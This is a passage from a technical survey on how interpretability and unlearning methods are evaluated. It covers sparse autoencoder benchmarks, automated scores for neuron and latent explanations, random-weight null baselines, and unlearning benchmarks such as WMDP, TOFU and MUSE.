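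Safety audits are a natural use for discovery, since auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Smith and colleagues list auditing among the promising signs for SAEs, and Peng and colleagues suggest using them to find out what influences automated decisions in areas like hiring. The closest completed work they describe examined human ratings of chatbot answers, of the kind developers use in training, and found that people often preferred toxic responses. That finding could help a developer clean up training data, but finding a hidden fault in a finished model may be harder. These cases support the use of SAEs, but they don't compare SAEs with better and worse reconstruction, so they don't show that better reconstruction made SAEs more useful.

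### Whether downstream benchmarks are proxies too

When Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench in December 2024, they called downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". Their first results suggested that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other designs. Three months later, after they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They now think many latents in the first set of SAEs were never active, which made absorption look rarer than it was.

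Other results depend on the details of the tests. Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations only in the larger of SAEBench's two language models, possibly because the smaller one represents professions and similar concepts less clearly. Sparse probing scores differed little between SAE designs. In AxBench's steering test, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the language model used as a judge gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that matched the chosen concept.

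Whether a downstream score is a proxy depends on what someone wants to know. If a company needs to detect harmful requests, accuracy on realistic requests is close to what it wants to measure, and the linear probe's higher score is a good reason to use the probe. The same score is only indirect evidence for the claim that SAEs reveal a model's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing "ultimately still a proxy metric" and point out that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage over ordinary probes. They suggest repeating the test on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the true features.

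## Automated scores for explanations of neurons and features

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. A person can do this for a few dozen latents, but large SAEs have millions. Researchers therefore have one language model write the explanations and another score them. Many papers also average these scores over a sample of latents or neurons to compare one SAE with another, or SAE latents with neurons.

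### Explain, then simulate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard three-step procedure and applied it to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

1. GPT-4 reads the five excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
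2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees only the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

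Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 10 and 0. The score is 50/√(75 × 100), or 0.58. A simulator that predicted 0, 5, 0 and 0 would score 1, because the correlation doesn't depend on scale.

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL scored only 0.15 on average. But more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, OpenAI interpreted this to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanations accounted for most of what strongly activated those neurons. OpenAI also warned that the explanations described correlations and might do very poorly on other kinds of text.

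Later papers used the score to measure whether people can understand a unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared latents with neurons, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods, and concluded from the latents' higher average scores that they were more interpretable. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses the correlation to measure how faithful an explanation is.

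No person takes part in this procedure, so the conclusion about human understanding needs a further assumption. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explanation that is written in a code people cannot read, or that gets a concept wrong, could still score highly if the simulator shares the code or the error.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, mostly to predict exact activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argued that this precision is unnecessary for latents, which are inactive on nearly all text, and that a good explanation should mainly let a reader predict whether a latent is active. They therefore treated explanations as yes-or-no classifiers.

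Detection tests whether an explanation picks out the right texts. A language model reads the explanation and a set of short texts, and decides which texts activate the latent. Fuzzing tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. The model reads texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations and their scores, scores fuzzing by balanced accuracy:

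balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected)

In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind both methods, described an early version of the test that had 50 correctly marked texts and 20 incorrectly marked ones. A scorer that accepted every text would be right on 71% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A scorer that accepted 45 of the 50 correctly marked texts and rejected 12 of the 20 incorrectly marked ones would have a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.6)/2, or 0.75.

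Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation, using the same open model for all three. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described particular texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is the best evidence that the scores are related to human judgement, although the raters judged explanations against texts in front of them and did not have to predict how a latent would behave on other texts.

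### One fuzzing item by hand

EleutherAI's post gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Here are two invented test items for it, in the format of Neuronpedia's stored tests. Each has 17 words, and we count each word as one token.

- **Correctly marked:** we asked them twice but the neighbours won't «stop» playing loud music after midnight on most weekdays
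- **Incorrectly marked:** the council will «repair» the old «bridge» before spring so drivers must take the «longer» road home

If the explanation is "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", a careful scorer accepts the first item and rejects the second. It would give the same answers if the explanation were just "the word 'stop'", which wrongly predicts that the latent is active on "bus stop". If the explanation were "'stop' after 'don't'", the scorer would wrongly reject the first item, where "stop" follows "won't".

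Suppose a test has 20 correctly marked texts, half with "don't" and half with "won't", and 5 incorrectly marked ones like the second item. The right explanation and the overly broad one both score 1. The overly narrow one matches 10 of the 20 and none of the 5, so it scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. The test would need items such as "the bus «stop»" to show that the broad explanation is wrong, and random texts seldom include them.

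EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. Its scorer also did very badly on incorrectly marked texts, which worried the researchers because random marks should be easy to reject.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Precision and recall distinguish these kinds of error. Precision is the share of inputs matching the explanation that activate the unit, and recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that match the explanation. The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) observes that most evaluations check only whether an explanation fits the inputs that activate a unit most, which measures recall alone.

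Simulation scores have a milder form of this problem. The usual test uses five excerpts with very strong activations and five random ones. When Cunningham and colleagues recomputed their scores with only random excerpts, the scores fell significantly, as Bills and colleagues had found before. Latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the comparison between methods changed less than the scores did.

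However, the random-only scores are probably too low, because each test covered only 640 tokens and a random sample that small usually contains no strong activation of a rare latent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore preferred the mixed test for small samples, but accepted that random text would be better if the sample were large enough.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score on the mixed test. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error can affect the score only when one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the explanation can score 1 even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

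To measure such errors directly, Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each explanation. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether it fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64, meaning the neurons were inactive in about a third of the cases where the explanations predicted activity. Average recall was 0.50, meaning the explanations missed half of the cases where the neurons were active. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

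The explanations still matched their neurons far better than chance. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, but the result does show that a researcher could not use the score to choose among the top explanations.

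### Prediction without causal effect

An explanation can predict when a neuron is active even if the neuron has little influence on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested influence by copying activations between two runs of the model. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

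They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which covered about 27% of the explanations. One task asked for the capital of a country. They chose neurons in three ways: by the scores of explanations that mentioned the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test inputs, and at random. Neurons chosen by explanation changed the answer about as often as random ones, except for numbers, where they changed it more often. Neurons chosen by their measured activations changed the answer much more often on every task, so choosing by explanation had missed influential neurons.

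No single neuron controlled the answer in any of the tasks tested. Even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, it took the top 20% of neurons to account for 80% of the effect. A correctly explained neuron could therefore fail this test because the model spreads the concept over hundreds of neurons. The results are strong evidence against using these explanations to choose neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that any particular explanation is wrong.

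Some latents with low detection or fuzzing scores may still be easy to understand by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made Gemma-2-9B produce words about reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the texts that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6. They also scored how well explanations described the effects of changing latents, and these scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores.

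### Two sanity checks for the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scoring formulas themselves. It describes each evaluation with two lists covering the same inputs. One contains the unit's activations, and the other records whether the concept in the explanation is present in each input.

Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and the inputs are pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has a recall of 1, because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 1, because both dogs activate the unit. Neither metric alone can identify "pet" as the best explanation. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5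 for "animal".

Their two checks generalise the example. Both start from correct labels for a unit:

- The **missing labels test** deletes about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- The **extra labels test** adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad.

A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They tested metrics on real units in vision and language models and on simulated units. The table shows, for some of the metrics, the share of real units whose score fell by more than 0.001.

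| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed both |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Correlation, half strongly activating inputs | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | yes |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed, including cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation is sound, but it fails when half of the inputs are chosen because they produce the strongest activations, as in the usual simulation test.

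Most of the failures come from units that are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and an explanation matches those 10 but also 10 others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it matches every active text and only 10 of the 9,990 inactive ones, but its precision is only 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts doesn't solve this, because a random sample of 100 inactive texts has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 10 errors.

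Oikarinen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and a metric that fails one can still be useful. They also tested how well the metrics ranked correct explanations above wrong ones for units with known meanings, such as the output units of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 on random inputs and 0.66 on the mixed sample. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81. Balanced accuracy is apparently much better at detecting a completely wrong explanation than one that is somewhat too broad.

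### Items that reveal their own answers

In the fuzzing example above, only the correctly marked text has a mark on its ninth word, which is the centre word. Anyone who noticed this could answer both items without reading the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports the same pattern in Neuronpedia's stored tests for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The site had cut 17-token windows around each latent's strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating examples had their peak on the centre token.

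As a null baseline, Chen scored a rule that has no access to the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 random latents, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. Another rule used only the number of marks and scored 0.969, because incorrect items had 3.6 marks on average and correct ones had 1.9.

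Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on incorrect items were instead in random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only about half of the tests. The result for the rule that counts marks is more reliable because it does not depend on where the marks are in incorrect items.

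Other test sets contain different giveaways. In 27 newer tests on Gemma latents, the peak could be anywhere in the window, and the centre rule scored 0.552. Counting marks scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. The current version of EleutherAI's program no longer centres its windows by default, but it always marks the same position in incorrect items.

OpenAI's simulation data have a related problem. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. Chen predicted activity on every token of those five and none on the rest, and scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it wasn't shown the order of the excerpts. Still, one can beat GPT-4's score by knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which tokens matter.

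It is less clear whether language models exploit the giveaways in fuzzing. For each of three models, Chen found 16 stored items where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, and the models answered most of these correctly. But the models also tended to score higher on latents where counting marks worked well. They may have used the number of marks, or such latents may be easier to explain.

Chen also tested whether the centred windows change which latents look best explained, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. For 49 latents, Chen cut new windows from ordinary web text, with the peak in a random position. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones, although the two sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive texts. The latents ranked fairly similarly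 on both sets (rank correlation 0.732), and Chen's prespecified test did not show that centring reordered them. With 49 latents and one scorer, the test could have missed a partial reordering.

On the new windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among latents. The best rule based on a single position scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information about the latents, although the stored scores could not establish this. Chen recommends publishing every explanation score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

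Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text corpus and the sampled examples affected scores more than the architecture did, and could change which latents ranked highest. A small difference in average score between two SAEs therefore means little unless the researchers scored both exactly the same way.

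## Random baselines that score almost as well as trained autoencoders

A null test checks a metric by removing what it is supposed to detect, keeping everything else the same, and measuring again. If the score barely moves, it was poor evidence for that thing. Control tasks do this for probes, and in 2025 and 2026 two groups did it for SAEs. One group trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. The other used trained language models but held part of each SAE at or near random values. Several standard scores hardly fell in either case.

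A near tie with a random baseline counts against an SAE only if a successful SAE should have clearly beaten the baseline. Suppose 90% of SAEs that had found a model's real concepts would reach a certain score, and so would 85% of SAEs that had not. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should, on seeing that score, raise their probability that the SAE had found real concepts from 50% to about 51%. The score is almost no reason to believe in the SAE, but it is no reason to doubt it either.

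### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They made random versions of these models in three ways:

- They used the weights that Pythia had before its first training step.
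- They replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, including the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.
- They replaced the other weights but kept the trained embeddings.

They also built a negative control in which a token's embedding changed each time the token appeared.

In many settings, SAEs on the random models had similar reconstruction and explanation scores to SAEs on the trained models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results. Explanation scores were low for the negative control, so a high score does require tokens to have stable vectors, but not that the network has learned anything.

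The explanation scores also did not reflect large differences between SAEs. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations clearly worse than standard SAEs, but their explanations scored about as well.

### Latents for single tokens

Latents that respond to one token seem to account for much of the similarity in scores. In a random version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname "Dovlatov". In the trained model, by contrast, one latent was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

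Heap and colleagues proposed measuring this difference by the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanation scores. The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fit their explanations, but the average score had hidden them.

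High entropy is a useful sign that a latent is abstract only when the latent also has a good explanation, and even the combination is just a proxy for abstractness. Latents in the negative control also had high entropy, but their explanations failed.

The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Some readers compared it to an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of SAEs accepted the result but blamed the evaluation. One argued that single-token latents are the easiest to explain because a language model only has to look for that token.

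The same commenter pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar test in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE trained on that model also had many single-token latents. Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the text alone does. By reading the latents, the researchers had therefore noticed a difference that did not show up later in average automated scores.

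This reply is compatible with the paper's revised title, which makes a claim about the metrics, not SAEs. It is a weaker defence of earlier studies that used average explanation scores as evidence that SAEs had found a model's concepts.

### Structure that comes from the text

A random transformer still turns each token into a different vector and mixes in vectors from earlier tokens, so its activations contain information about the text. An SAE latent for "Stark" describes some of that information. The null test therefore removes what the model learned but leaves plenty of information for an SAE to find.

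Heap and colleagues investigated where this structure comes from. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with random noise of the same mean and variance. As expected, SAEs could describe the feature-based data much more sparsely than the noise. But when they passed both datasets through a small random network and trained SAEs on its outputs, the difference nearly disappeared.

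A random network can produce outputs that an SAE can reconstruct sparsely even when the input is noise, so it seems to do more than preserve sparse structure already in its input. Pretrained word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. These results are another reason not to treat a good trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity as evidence of learned concepts.

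Two SAEs can reach the same explained variance by reconstructing different things, so similar scores don't show that an SAE on a trained model finds only what an SAE on a random model finds. If the trained model represents both words and abstract ideas, an SAE could capture some of each and score no higher than one that captures only words.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment had shown that high explained variance can go with poor recovery of known features, ran the opposite kind of test. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and they repeated them on layer 19 and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents. They trained three restricted versions on the same data as the ordinary SAEs:

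- The **frozen decoder** has random directions that never change. Training can adjust only when each latent is active and how strongly. It tests whether the SAE needs to learn directions.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. It tests whether small changes of direction are enough.
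- The **frozen encoder** has random weights for detecting when a latent should be active. Training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. It tests whether the SAE needs to learn which inputs each latent responds to.

In the paper's summary of results, a baseline scores 0.79 against a fully trained SAE's 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test uses the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts.

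The editing test copies latent values from one word to another. For instance, copying them from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

These four figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives more results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

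| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder scores close to trained autoencoders on reconstruction and editing, and the fully frozen decoder does so on probing. No single baseline comes close on every metric. Still, a researcher who saw only a probing score of 0.69 or an editing score of 0.73 could not have told that much of the SAE was random.

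### How much the restricted SAEs can learn

A null baseline should be built to lack the target property, and it is debatable whether these SAEs are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore almost never point exactly at a feature, so they conclude that its good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

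But a latent can align substantially with a feature without pointing exactly at it. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f also has length one, so its similarity is 0.8 with r, which the restriction allows, and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can make a latent nearly 30 times as aligned with a feature as chance would.

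Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With the limit at 0.95, a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. This is better evidence that the probing and editing scores are insensitive to the decoder's directions, though the SAE could still learn something.

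The encoder was still trained in both decoder variants. Explanation scores and probing results depend on when latents are active, and the encoder determines this, so freezing the decoder limits them only indirectly. The results therefore cannot show that learning was unnecessary for those scores.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary SAEs learn in a similar way. One JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and finished at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs gain most of their reconstruction accuracy from small adjustments. The rest of training might still help the SAE find concepts, even if it adds little to explained variance.

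The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to a null baseline, and it also did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Its one-latent probing score of 0.638 was still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this kind of success to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 random directions, the best match for a given concept would have an expected similarity of about 0.09, several times the typical 0.02. The probing test uses labelled examples to search for a latent that matches the concept, so some of the score comes from the search.

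### Whether the small gaps matter

How much a gap of 0.03 matters depends on the range of scores a metric can produce. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 on causal editing, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method trained specifically for the task, so the useful range is roughly 0.5 to 0.87.

On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on editing and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama, the fully trained SAE scored 0.533. With scores this low, a near tie mainly shows that none of the SAEs could edit facts well. On layer 12, which is more informative, the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing, while the soft-frozen decoder kept all of it.

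Small gaps in probing accuracy can also mean sizeable differences in error. With five latents on layer 19, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE was right 90.0% of the time and the best restricted version 82.9%, so the restricted version made about 70% more mistakes. That difference could matter to someone building a detector.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons for each of three metrics. The fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. Each result came from only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the scores were equal. But the 30 comparisons included some random starting schemes that worked poorly, which made it easier for the trained SAEs to score higher.

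The results are therefore too mixed to show that trained SAEs learned nothing, but they do show that a good score on one of these metrics, reported without a baseline, is weak evidence of how much the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues revised their own conclusion similarly. In a February 2026 abstract, they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract for the ICML 2026 version, they wrote instead that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

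### Metrics that respond to training

Other null tests have found larger differences between trained and random models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies computation instead of activations. It trains one SAE on the input to a part of the network and another on the output, then measures how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes. These effects form a table called the Jacobian, which is sparse when each output latent depends on only a few input latents. Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in random ones, and training the SAEs to make the Jacobians sparse widened the difference. Explanation scores for these SAEs were very similar to those for ordinary SAEs, so the scores would not have revealed this structure.

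*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applied null tests to several metrics for SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images with text, using an untrained SAE and random activations as baselines. TAPAScore and both versions of a metric that matches latents to human-labelled concepts passed. Another metric, CKNNA, passed with random activations, which scored low, but failed with the untrained SAE, which scored higher than the trained ones.

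Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three restricted versions, use several random seeds where possible, and report the gap between the trained and restricted SAEs separately for each metric. Even a large gap needs careful interpretation, because explained variance, which separated the trained SAEs from the restricted ones in every comparison, can be higher for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one.

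## What unlearning benchmarks measure

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to find knowledge inside a model, and unlearning to remove some of it. One reason to remove it is that European data protection law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, which a model may have partly memorised. Another is that authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training on their work. Developers also worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

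Retraining without the material would deal with most of these requests, but it costs too much to repeat for each one. An older technique splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models that a request affects. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider this rarely practical for large language models, because it needs a special training setup and a lot of storage. Researchers therefore usually alter the trained model.

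### How the main methods work

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the cross-entropy loss on the forget set, which lowers the probability the model gives that text. This loss has no upper limit because it keeps rising as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. Training therefore has no natural stopping point, and continuing too long ruins the model's other abilities.

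Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −L_forget + α L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the cross-entropy losses on the two sets, and α determines how much the retained text counts. Setting α to 0 gives gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose one layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training. If M_old(t) and M_new(t) are the layer's activations on token t before and after the change, RMU minimises

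L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

loss = L_forget + α L_retain

The number c makes the target vector long. Training keeps activations on ordinary text close to what they were, but pulls every activation on hazardous text towards this one long, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot process properly. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The loss does not measure whether the weights still store the facts.

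### Three benchmarks and their pass marks

Researchers usually report two scores. Forget accuracy is the unlearned model's accuracy on the material it should have lost, and retain accuracy is its accuracy on the material it should have kept. By the simplest standard, a method succeeds if forget accuracy is low and retain accuracy is nearly unchanged.

The WMDP benchmark follows this version. Its final release has 3,668 four-option questions related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material rather than that material itself. To unlearn this knowledge, Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from GitHub as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They measured retained knowledge with MMLU, a general test of academic subjects. RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%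 on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. In September 2026, *TULIP*, which proposes a newer method, still treated WMDP accuracy near 25% as a sign of more effective unlearning.

TOFU uses a stricter test. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 answers. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers could also fine-tune a reference model that had never seen the forgotten ones. For each question they calculate

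truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that could not tell them apart would have a ratio near 1.

The "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's. A high value means the test found no clear difference. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions (2 authors) but about 0.0007 with 200 (10 authors). Scores for forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

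The passing score also varies between papers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, while *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) requires 0.1. A method called FLAT scored 0.084 on Llama 3, so it passes only the first threshold.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether a model can still recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. It also checks whether the model keeps its other knowledge and copes with larger and repeated removal requests. Answers are scored by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The table shows some of the results for news.

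| Model | Score on forget questions | Score on retain questions | Privacy leakage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it never saw, presumably because its guesses share some words with the right answers. An unlearned model should ideally match that score, so 31 is a better result than 0. Gradient ascent scored 0 because it destroyed the model, which could no longer answer the retain questions either.

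Gradient difference scored within about 2 points of the retrained model on the forget questions, but it had the worst privacy leakage in the table. Privacy leakage measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten articles from unseen ones using the probability the model assigns to their text, relative to the same attack on the retrained model. The attacker's AUROC was 0.47 for the retrained model, no better than guessing. Gradient difference's leakage of 108.1% means its AUROC was 108.1% higher, or about 0.98. The method had made the forgotten articles so improbable that an attacker could nearly always identify them.

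### Suppression, removal and retrain-equivalence

People take low accuracy on the forget set as evidence for three different claims: that the model does not output the answers (suppression), that its weights carry no information about the answers (removal), and that it behaves like a model trained without the forget set (retrain-equivalence).

Deeb and Roger define removal with mutual information. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Removal requires

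I(U(θ); Y) = 0

One example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training texts reflected this. If unlearning had removed the date, the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. This condition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why the example uses dates only a year apart.

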